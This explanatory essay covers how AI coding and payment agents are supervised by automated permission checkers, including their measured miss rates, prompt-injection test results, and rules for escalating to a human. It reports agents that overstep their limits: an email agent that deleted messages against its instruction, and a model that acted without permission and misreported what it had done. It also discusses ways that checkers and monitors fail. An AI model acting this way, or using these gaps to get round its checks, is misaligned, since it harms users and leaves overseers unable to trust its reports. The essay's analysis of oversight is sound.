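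A company that wants a person to approve certain commands even in auto mode can write an "ask" rule, which Claude Code applies before the checker sees the command. These rules match text, so a rule for commands that begin with `git push` won't catch the same operation if the agent inserts an option between the two words.

#### After a block

When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

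Developers often run agents from scripts, with nobody at the screen. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. In current versions, the agent keeps working without the blocked action unless the developer has set up another way to answer prompts. Without such a setup, the run has a reference, a checker and a response, but no way to reach a person while it is in progress.

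### Error rates and the problem of vague consent

A checker can block harmless actions or let dangerous ones through. Anthropic tested for the first error on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, and for the second on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
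| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more overreach through. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. Even if the cases had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

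In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified that the agent was about to do something dangerous, such as overwrite a branch or delete data, but it treated something vague as consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the checker took this to cover a force-push. In other cases, the checker applied the user's approval of an earlier, similar action to a new one.

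Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness with deliberately ambiguous requests. Across 253 actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of the overreach. It missed 70.3% among actions that reached the checker, and part of the difference came from edits inside the project, which skip the checker. Ji and colleagues chose hard cases and tested an early version, so the 81% does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary work. The result does suggest that the 17% depends heavily on how clearly users say what they want.

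Checkers can do much better when the authorisation is explicit. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, kept each operation fixed and changed only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be allowed under an active delegation and forbidden after someone had withdrawn that delegation. Half of the cases were permitted and half forbidden, so a checker that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Two of the eight checkers were right on all 160 test cases. Another, which screens for harmful content rather than authorisation, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

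The same experiment shows why a count of blocked actions can make a checker look better than it is. When Jing and colleagues asked one small model for a structured review, it failed to give a usable answer in at least 117 of the 160 cases. The system blocked all of those operations, so the failures looked like caution. A company testing a checker needs to count both the permitted actions it lets through and the forbidden ones it stops.

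#### 100,000 actions

The number of mistakes a user sees also depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, an assumed rate chosen for the arithmetic. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are harmless. With Anthropic's two error rates, the checker would sort them like this:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 |
| Harmless | about 400 | about 99,500 |

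The checker blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, but if about one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one block in six would be for a dangerous action. If one in 10,000 were dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the checker would stop about eight dangerous ones, miss about two, and block about 400 harmless ones, so nearly every block would be a false alarm.

The fast filter alone would stop 93 of the 100 dangerous actions but block almost 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the second stage lets through ten more dangerous actions but avoids about 8,100 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed action could do. It would be reasonable for a developer's test project, but not if each miss sent $100,000 to a fraudster.

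False alarms are less disruptive in auto mode than they would be at a human checkpoint, because the agent usually gets the block as feedback and tries something else. The 400 blocked harmless actions would mostly lead to retries rather than interruptions. The calculation is rough because it combines error rates from two different sets of actions.

### Harm that a command doesn't show

Clear permission doesn't help if the checker can't determine what an action will do. People face this problem when a prompt shows them `python3 setup.py` without the contents of the script, and so does a checker that reads only the command. Auto mode's checker can examine a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the text appears in the agent's tool calls. It has less information when the agent runs a script that was already in the project.

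*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that deletes old build files and builds the program again. What it deletes depends on a separate file, the Makefile, so the command removes temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the agent's working environment. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which network connections it attempted. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the effects fit the request, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

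Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The comparison favours a system that observes effects, because the researchers designed the tasks so that reading the command would not reveal the harm.

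This approach works only for effects that the system can contain and undo. Caper turns off outside network access while it tests a command, because restoring a saved state can't bring back data that has left the machine. The invoice company couldn't test a real bank transfer this way, but it could test the change to its own ledger and have the checker examine that before releasing the money.

### Serious harm in real sessions

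Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a 10-point scale. Anthropic's example of a 7 is deleting rows from a live database.

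The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode was still optional in those months, so users were not randomly assigned to it. Those who switched it on may have been more experienced or may have given their agents different tasks. Cautious developers may also have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

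The percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions for minor reasons more often, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would fall even if serious harm were just as common overall. A model graded the sessions, and Anthropic published the percentages without saying how many sessions they were based on. On its own, the result is weak evidence that auto mode caused the lower rate, but it is consistent with the experiment with the testers, which didn't need random assignment because the people and the checker judged the same commands.

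### Rollout and the advice on high-stakes work

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the next week, on the same plans. Its current documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, with some exceptions. For example, sessions still start with manual approval for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules.

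Anthropic's advice is more cautious than the default. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. It does not offer the checker as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. To follow this advice, users need to know which group they belong to, and people who approve by habit may well think they are being careful.

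### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a similar design but puts the check in a different place. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It can act freely within those limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the checker steps in when the agent asks to do something outside them.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
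|---|---|---|
| What needs a check | Most actions other than reading, project edits and those the user's rules allow | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or use tools that need approval |
| What the checker reads | User's messages, standing instructions and tool calls | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| When repeated blocks halt the agent | Three in a row or twenty in a session | Three in a row or ten of the last fifty reviews in one turn |

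OpenAI gives its checker more evidence than Anthropic does. OpenAI's checker can see what a command returned and, rarely, look up missing facts itself. But it also reads the agent's account of its work and text from outside sources, both of which Anthropic removes because it fears they will mislead the checker. OpenAI's checker doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. Neither company has published a test that isolates the effect of this choice across both products, so it's hard to say which approach is better.

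*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720, but the checker approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

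Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overreached. This figure isn't directly comparable to auto mode's 83%, which came from real actions and a different definition of the task. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of the exact action, and the checker can still deny the retry if the policy forbids it.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review. The evaluation tested whether instructions hidden in material that an agent reads could make the agent do something harmful. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap seems to come from the models rather than the checkers, because the success rate without a checker was 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol.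 Auto-review therefore prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't a defence against a model that is hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or do damage inside the sandbox, which the checker doesn't monitor.

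### Is this just a machine gate?

For any single action, the design merely replaces a human reviewer with an automated one. The agent still proposes an action, and something else still permits or refuses it. OpenAI's documentation calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

A manager who rejects one payment to an unapproved supplier settles only that case. If she writes a ban on such payments into the payment policy, the checker can apply it to all 1,200 payments an hour. The company can also test the checker on the same planted errors every time it changes the policy. Repeating the test with human reviewers is slow, and they may recognise the errors the second time.

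But the objection is stronger for the way many people are likely to use these tools. A developer who types one sentence and keeps the default settings has written very little of the reference. Anthropic or OpenAI wrote most of the rules, and a model interprets what the sentence permits. Most of the auto mode errors that Anthropic examined occurred in that interpretation. The developer's intent still matters, but it controls less than the phrase "human-as-reference" suggests.

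An automatic checker can also repeat the same mistake across every agent it checks. If it misreads a clause in the payment policy, all 40 agents can make the same wrong payment, whereas 40 human reviewers would probably not all misread it. Telukunta and colleagues recommend using different models on critical paths so that they are less likely to fail together. But adding checkers also increases refusals. When Jing and colleagues required a second model to agree with their best one on 1,215 access requests, the second model prevented one wrong approval but vetoed 171 requests that the policy allowed.

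The objection also holds when a company neglects its side of the design. If the manager never reviews the payment policy again and nobody answers the exceptions, only the automatic check is left.

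## When the reference is incomplete, outdated or lost

A checker can work perfectly and still let through a payment the company doesn't want to make. Suppose a supplier delivers $6,200 worth of faulty parts. The purchasing manager decides to withhold payment until replacements arrive and tells her colleagues, but nobody changes the payment policy. The supplier is on the approved list, the bank account is the one on file, and the invoice matches the order and the delivery record. An agent proposes the payment, the checker approves it, and the company pays the supplier.

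### Tracking error and reference error

Control engineers call the gap between the reference and the result the tracking error. An agent that pays an invoice twice makes a tracking error, because the policy forbids double payment. With the faulty parts, the agent followed the policy, but the policy didn't express what the company wanted. "Reference error" is a convenient name for that gap, though not an established one for AI agents. If *w* is what the person wants, *r* is the recorded reference and *y* is the result, then

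*w* − *y* = (*w* − *r*) + (*r* − *y*)

where (*w* − *r*) is the reference error and (*r* − *y*) is the tracking error. Suppose someone wants a room at 21°C but sets the thermostat to 20°C, and the room is at 18°C. It is three degrees too cold, one because of the setting and two because of the heating.

The same division applies to payments, although they can't be subtracted like temperatures. A checker has the policy and the proposed payment, so it can compare them. But the policy is its only record of what the purchasing manager wants, so it can't detect that the policy is wrong.

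Better tracking can make the result worse. If the thermostat is mistakenly set to 23°C and a weak boiler only gets the room to 21°C, the errors cancel out and the person is comfortable until someone repairs the boiler. Similarly, a clerk who quietly held back payments for faulty goods would have made up for the gap in the company's policy, and agents that follow the policy exactly remove that protection.

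If a language model acting as the checker had access to the complaint, it might guess that the company wouldn't want to pay. But it would then be applying its own idea of the company's wishes, which can be wrong, as when auto mode's checker treated a vague request as consent. People usually discover reference errors when they compare the results with what they wanted.

Writing a more careful policy helps only up to a point. *The Human at the Console*, a chapter of an online book, compares a requirements document to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail. The document leaves out whatever nobody thought of at the time, though the user can often point it out after seeing the finished product. The chapter also cites the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them, so the wording of the question affects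 the answer. That applies more to website design than to payments, since a company knows in advance that it doesn't want fraud. But a payment policy can go out of date. A $10,000 limit may have suited the company when it had ten suppliers and be far too low now that it has 300.

### If nobody can interrupt the machine

The classic warning about reference error comes from the founder of cybernetics. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people who use a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His argument has four premises:

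1. Machines can act faster than people can understand what they are doing.
2. People can intervene effectively only if they have the right information in time.
3. Some actions are irreversible.
4. People communicate their purposes incompletely, and machines carry out what they receive literally.

To support the premise about speed, Wiener cited checkers programs that could beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of playing and learning. He expected people to understand some machines' methods only long after the machines had finished their tasks. The 40 invoice agents fit this description, since nobody can follow a payment every three seconds. However, the company can release payments more slowly than the agents propose them. It could hold them all until the evening, but it would then pay later.

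The premise about information is at least as important. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense the position of his limbs. An off switch is similarly useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. In another of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Six months is ample time to stop a factory, so the owner failed because he didn't know about the unsold bottles, not because the machines were too fast. Agents leave detailed logs, but a person can have a complete record and still be uninformed, as with the 7,230-word log that Passi and Singh describe.

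The premise about irreversible actions applies to many bank transfers but to few file edits under version control.

The premise that machines follow instructions literally is now the most outdated. Wiener illustrated it with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Language models can infer much of what their users leave unsaid, and one that ran the bottle factory might well ask about sales. But a model can also infer the wrong purpose and act on it.

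The argument therefore holds for only some agent actions. It applies fully to a large, irreversible payment that goes out immediately, but not to a file edit, because people can find out later that the purpose was wrong and correct it. Even for the payment, the purpose only has to be right when the money leaves, and it can change afterwards. The company can respond to Wiener either by specifying its purposes better or by restoring its ability to intervene.

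### Keeping the reference open to revision

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses control theory to argue that nobody should expect to specify a purpose perfectly in advance. He imagines a self-driving car that must drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. If its programmers could predict the weather, the friction of the road and the movements of every other car, they could plan all the steering beforehand. In practice, small errors would build up until the car left the road. A car with sensors needs a much less exact plan because it can correct its errors on the way.

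Shah compares a complete advance statement of human values to the plan for the car without sensors. New technologies and circumstances will change what people want in ways nobody can predict, so an AI system that acts for a long time on a narrower understanding of their wishes needs updated information about those wishes. A person doesn't have to confirm the system's course every few steps, since the system could get this information in other ways.

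Shah also identifies two problems with his comparison. The driver of a car knows the destination, while people often have to work out what they want as they go. Also, a system that pursues its current estimate of what people want has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that estimate, because a future version with a different goal would do worse by its present standard.

Assistance games offer an answer to the problem of a system that resists correction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced the idea in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". In their model, a person and a machine play a game with a shared reward that depends on the person's goal. Only the person knows this goal. The machine assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it observes the person. Information about the person's actual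 goal can therefore help it earn more reward.

The same four researchers applied this reasoning to a machine with an off switch. The machine can act, do nothing or let the person decide. If *U* is the action's value to the person, acting is worth E[*U*] on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person allows the action only when *U* is positive, letting them decide is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

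Suppose an invoice has a 95% chance of being genuine and a 5% chance of being fraudulent. Paying it today earns a $200 discount if it is genuine but loses $6,200 if it is fraudulent.

| What the agent does | Average value to the company |
|---|---|
| Pays | 0.95 × $200 − 0.05 × $6,200 = −$120 |
| Doesn't pay | $0 |
| Asks a manager who always judges correctly | 0.95 × $200 = $190 |

If the agent were certain that the invoice was genuine, asking would add nothing, because paying and asking would both be worth $200. The manager's answer is valuable because the agent is uncertain.

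The result also depends on how well the manager judges invoices. If she approved every genuine invoice but stopped only one fraudulent invoice in seven, asking her would lose the company about $76 on average, which is worse than not paying. The calculation ignores the cost of her time.

A more basic limitation is that an agent has no reason to ask when it is confident but wrong. The invoice for the faulty parts met every condition in the policy, so an agent would have had reason to ask about it only if it considered that the policy might be incomplete. Assistance games show why such doubt is useful, but not how to give a language model the right amount of it.

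*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of people rather than the machine, as their ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People in control must also be able to change their goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit their own.

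Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that tells a driver to deliver a load by a certain time. When bad weather closes the road, the instruction no longer serves the company's wider goal of delivering goods on time and at a reasonable cost. The company has to choose another form of transport, accept a delay or cancel the delivery. The faulty parts create the same kind of conflict. Paying invoices promptly normally helps the buyer get the supplies it needs, but here the buyer would lose its leverage over the supplier.

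On this account, a company can lose control without any agent disobeying it, for example if the only employee who understood the policy file left and nobody else dared change it. The company also doesn't need to direct every action to be in control. Chin and colleagues compare this kind of control to a shepherd using a dog to move a flock without controlling each sheep. Their definition is less helpful on how much control is enough, because they leave the meaning of "reliably" to the people who set the goal.

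### How often people can revise the reference

A manager who rewrites the policy every hour is outside the loop if the agents keep paying under the old version when she is away. If the policy expires daily and the agents stop until she renews it, she is in the loop for starting each day's payments, but not for the individual payments.

How often she revises the policy does affect how much each revision covers:

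| How often the policy changes | Payments proposed under each version |
|---|---|
| Every 13 weeks | 624,000 |
| Every 40-hour week | 48,000 |
| Every hour | 1,200 |
| Every three seconds | 1 |

In the last row, writing a new policy has become the same job as deciding on a payment. The policy would have stopped saving her much work long before that point.

Frequent revision also causes trouble if the results arrive slowly. Suppose suppliers take a month to complain about wrongly rejected invoices. A manager who adjusts the policy every week could loosen the same rule four times before she learns what the first change did. Control engineers face the same problem with nested loops, so they usually make the outer loop several times slower than the inner one to keep it from overcorrecting.

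This is a reason to wait before adjusting a rule based on its results, but not before acting on news. The purchasing manager knew about the faulty parts the day they arrived. She needed a quick way to put one supplier on hold, and waiting for the quarterly policy review would only have let more payments through.

### More situations than rules

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave a general reason why rules don't cover every situation. In his 1956 law of requisite variety, he stated that a system can keep its results within bounds only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances it faces. He used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can be in.

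Suppose invoices can go wrong in 12 ways, each of which needs a different response, and the company's rules provide four responses. At least eight kinds of problem will then get the wrong response, however cleverly the company assigns them. Ashby's law puts this in terms of outcomes. If no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

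With 12 disturbances and four responses, at least one response has to be used for three or more disturbances. The company then gets at least three different outcomes, when it wanted only the one in which the right supplier receives the right amount.

Fraudsters and suppliers will keep producing situations that the policy's writer didn't foresee, so the company also has to decide what happens to payments that no rule covers. The company will lose money if the checker allows them and face delays if it blocks them. Sending them to a manager allows a much larger range of responses, since she can inspect the parts, phone the supplier or negotiate a discount.

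Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in operation. Their example is a heating system that is powerful enough for a blizzard but has settings that never let it run at full power. A checker that could reduce or defer a payment has the same weakness if the company has configured it only to block. They also point out that a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year won't keep a room comfortable. An annual policy review would be similarly ineffective against fraudsters who change their methods every month.

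Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding* applies Ashby's law to software developers who can't read all the code their agents write. It recommends reducing the variety that reaches developers, for example with a dashboard that alerts them only when a measure of success falls below 98%. It also recommends extending their influence by writing standards into files that every agent reads.

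A dashboard can miss problems its designer didn't think to measure. Thoughtworks therefore suggests that a developer pick three complex code changes at random each week and review them in depth. In its hypothetical example, the developer finds code that passed every test but stores data in a way that will become too slow as the system grows. The tests were part of the reference but omitted something the developer wanted, so only a person looking beyond them would have found the problem. The article includes no measurements of how well this works, and three changes a week is a tiny sample of what a group of agents can produce.

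### An instruction that disappeared

An agent can also start with a correct reference and lose it while running. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent may compress the earlier text to make room, a process called compaction. If the compressed version leaves out an instruction, the agent carries on without it.

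In February 2026, OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email and calendars, reportedly deleted hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer to shut it down.

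Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, gives a similar account, but both articles rely on what Yue posted online. She also published a screenshot in which the agent wrote that it had broken her instruction. The screenshot supports her account of the deletions but is poor evidence of their cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what went wrong. Yue was not certain of the cause either. She had removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files and wondered whether she had missed something. The story also grew as people repeated it. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox".

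If Yue's explanation is right, neither her wishes nor her original instruction had changed. The agent was working from a different version of the instruction, which can be called *r*′. The total error then has three parts:

*w* − *y* = (*w* − *r*) + (*r* − *r*′) + (*r*′ − *y*)

The middle term is the part of the reference that was lost. A checker with its own copy of Yue's instruction could have detected the mismatch and blocked the deletions, but one that read the same compressed text as the agent would have found nothing wrong.

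Yue's checkpoint was only an instruction to the agent. The agent could still delete emails without her answer, so she was never in the loop in the strict sense. With a real checkpoint, the harness would have held each deletion until she approved it, even if the agent had lost her instruction. Giving the agent a login that could read emails but not delete them would also have prevented unapproved deletions.

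After the deletions, the agent told Yue that it had saved a rule in its memory that it must get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may be more likely to survive the next compaction, but it still works only if the model follows it.

The incident fits only part of Wiener's argument. Yue could see what the agent was doing and knew she wanted it to stop. In Wiener's medical comparison, her problem was like paralysis rather than ataxia, because she had the information but not the means to act on it.

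### A model that exceeded its authority

An agent can also exceed clear limits, which is a tracking error. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for this reason. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the decision. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools and services when that could be unsafe. OpenAI called this a problem with "scope authorization".

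The tests also found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times gave inaccurate accounts of what it had or hadn't done. This is a separate problem for supervision because the evidence used to check the agent may be wrong. If an agent reports that it paid one invoice when it paid two, a checker that relies on the report will miss the second payment. The checker needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the tool calls or the bank's records.

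GPT-6.1 Astra was a step backwards in staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had said that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

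Chin and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in general terms. Giving a subsystem more freedom helps it deal with unexpected problems but also gives it more ways to act against its owner's goals. In a design with a checker, an agent that has learned to be persistent may treat a block from the checker as one more obstacle to get around.

The decision shows that OpenAI took the problem seriously enough to delay a product, but not how often the model overstepped. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model's slides, documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely. That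 claim is about the finished work, and a model could produce exactly the spreadsheet a user asked for while opening files it had no permission to read.

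## Escalation: which cases reach a person, and whether that person is ready

Sending a payment to a manager for review is worthwhile only if the loss she is likely to prevent is larger than the cost of the review. A company can turn this into a rule for its checker, but the rule depends on the chance that a particular payment is wrong and the chance that the manager would notice, and both are hard to estimate.

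### A rule for escalation

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it runs, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *c* the cost of a review, including the cost of delay. If the action runs without review, the expected loss is *pL*. If a person reviews it, the company pays *c* and still loses *L* whenever the action is wrong and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Review is the cheaper choice when

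*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a wrong payment costs $5,000 and a review costs $4. If the reviewer catches 90% of wrong payments, the company should escalate any payment with more than about a 0.09% chance of being wrong, or one in 1,125. If she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, each review prevents less loss on average, so the threshold rises to about 0.59%, or one in 170, and the company should send her fewer cases.

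The company needs an estimate of *p* for each payment, because escalation saves work only if the company can tell suspicious payments from ordinary ones. If it knew only the average, that one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the rule would send all 1,200 payments an hour to the 90% reviewer and none to the 13.6% reviewer.

The rule also leaves out good payments that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If she rejects 2% of them and each mistake loses a $200 discount, these mistakes add about $4 to the average cost of a review. For the 90% reviewer, the threshold then doubles to about 0.18%.

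Another omission is the checker's option to block a payment without asking anyone. Suppose blocking a good payment also costs $200, and ignore the reviewer's wrongful rejections. Asking the 90% reviewer is cheapest when *p* is between 0.09% and 28%. Below that range the company should pay without asking, and above it the checker should block. For the 13.6% reviewer, the range shrinks to between 0.59% and 4.3%.

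Finally, the rule treats *d*, the reviewer's detection rate, as fixed. That rate can fall as she receives more prompts, so escalating one more doubtful invoice may make her slightly worse at judging the others.

### Older versions of the rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out a similar rule in pattern recognition. He analysed machines that sort patterns into classes, such as printed characters into letters, and can decline to classify a doubtful one, which engineers call the reject option. If the penalty is *c* for a rejection and *L* for an error, the machine should reject any pattern whose chance of being misclassified is above *c*/*L*. Chow's rule matches the escalation rule with *d* = 1, because he gave every rejection the same penalty and didn't count mistakes by whoever handled the rejected pattern afterwards.

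DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same reasoning to language models. The agent acts only if its estimated chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*/*L*. If a review costs $4 (*c*) and a wrong action loses $5,000 (*L*), the agent would have to be 99.92% sure. They also prove that a consistent bias in the agent's estimates raises the expected cost. An overconfident agent acts on cases it should escalate, and an underconfident one wastes the reviewer's time on cases it should handle itself.

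"Learning to defer", which David Madras and colleagues developed in 2018 and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag extended in 2020, takes the person's ability into account. Researchers train a model on people's past decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it can hand over the cases where a person is likely to do better. An agent may struggle to recognise a forged invoice, but sending it to the manager achieves little if she can't recognise it either. She can help more with a dispute about faulty parts, because she can go and look at them.

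Most of this research assumes that the person decides the case from scratch. At a checkpoint, she usually sees the agent's proposal first, which may influence her. Her accuracy when working alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how often she will catch the agent's mistakes.

### What each trigger misses

Few companies have a trustworthy estimate of *p* for every action, so they use signs that are easier to observe.

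| Trigger | A payment that reaches the manager | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The agent can't tell whether two invoices are for the same order | A mistake the agent is sure about |
| Irreversibility | A transfer that the bank can't recall | An editable change to a supplier's record that later misdirects a payment |
| Spending limit | An invoice for $14,000 | Two invoices for $7,000 each |
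| Policy conflict | An invoice with new bank details | A payment that the policy should forbid but doesn't |
| Repeated blocks | A payment that the checker has blocked three times | A wrong payment that the checker allows the first time |

Whether irreversibility is a useful trigger depends on the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls that outside developers' agents made with its models. Claude classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is about right, a company could require approval for every irreversible action without interrupting most agents often. But the 40 invoice agents send money all day, so the trigger would fire for nearly every payment and wouldn't help the manager choose which ones to review.

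A spending limit catches large mistakes, but it applies to each payment separately. Tallam argues that existing authorisation software generally has this weakness, because it checks one request at a time and keeps no record of earlier ones. An agent might be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an outside email, but doing both in one session could leak the file. The remedy is to base the decision on the session's history. For invoices, the checker could add up what all 40 agents have paid a supplier that week and apply the limit to the total.

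Delegation can hide a policy conflict in a similar way. Suppose a clerk who may spend up to $1,000 gives a task to an agent with a $10,000 limit. A checker that looks only at the agent's limit would allow a $6,000 payment. In Tallam's design, the checker follows the whole chain of delegation and allows only what every member may do, so the $1,000 limit would apply.

The most serious gap is in catching confident errors, which give neither the agent nor the checker reason for doubt. No trigger in the table would have singled out the payment for faulty parts. Irreversibility would not have distinguished it, because all the other bank transfers that day were just as irreversible. Only an audit or someone who knew about the parts could have caught it.

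### Whether agents ask for help

An agent could make up for some of these gaps by noticing that it lacks information and asking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this on 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks, each with several necessary facts removed, made vague or contradicted. One database question, for example, was about "quick pit stops" but didn't give the number of seconds that counted as quick. Reviewers checked that an agent couldn't find or easily guess the missing answers.

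The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. Another language model checked each question against a list of facts missing from the task. If the question was about one of those facts, the model supplied it. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". Each agent had three attempts at each task and passed if any succeeded.

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, must ask | Coding tasks, all facts given | Coding tasks, must ask |
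|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The pass rates understate how good the agents were at asking, because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each gap would pass a task with four gaps only 41% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure, though still a poor one. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% in the database tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14.0%. In the coding tasks, no model resolved more than 36.2%.

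Asking more often isn't enough, since an agent could ask about everything. Trinh and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of questions that concerned a real gap. They combined the two measures as

2 × precision × share of gaps resolved ÷ (precision + share of gaps resolved)

An agent that resolved 80% of the gaps but asked 50 questions, of which 8% were relevant, would score 14.5%. The best score in either set of tasks was Claude's 57.5% on the database tasks, where just over half of its questions were relevant.

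The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without noticing that anything was missing, which is the confident error again. Claude sometimes did notice. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A low-confidence trigger could catch that kind of failure if the checker had access to the reasoning, but it would not catch the GPT models' errors.

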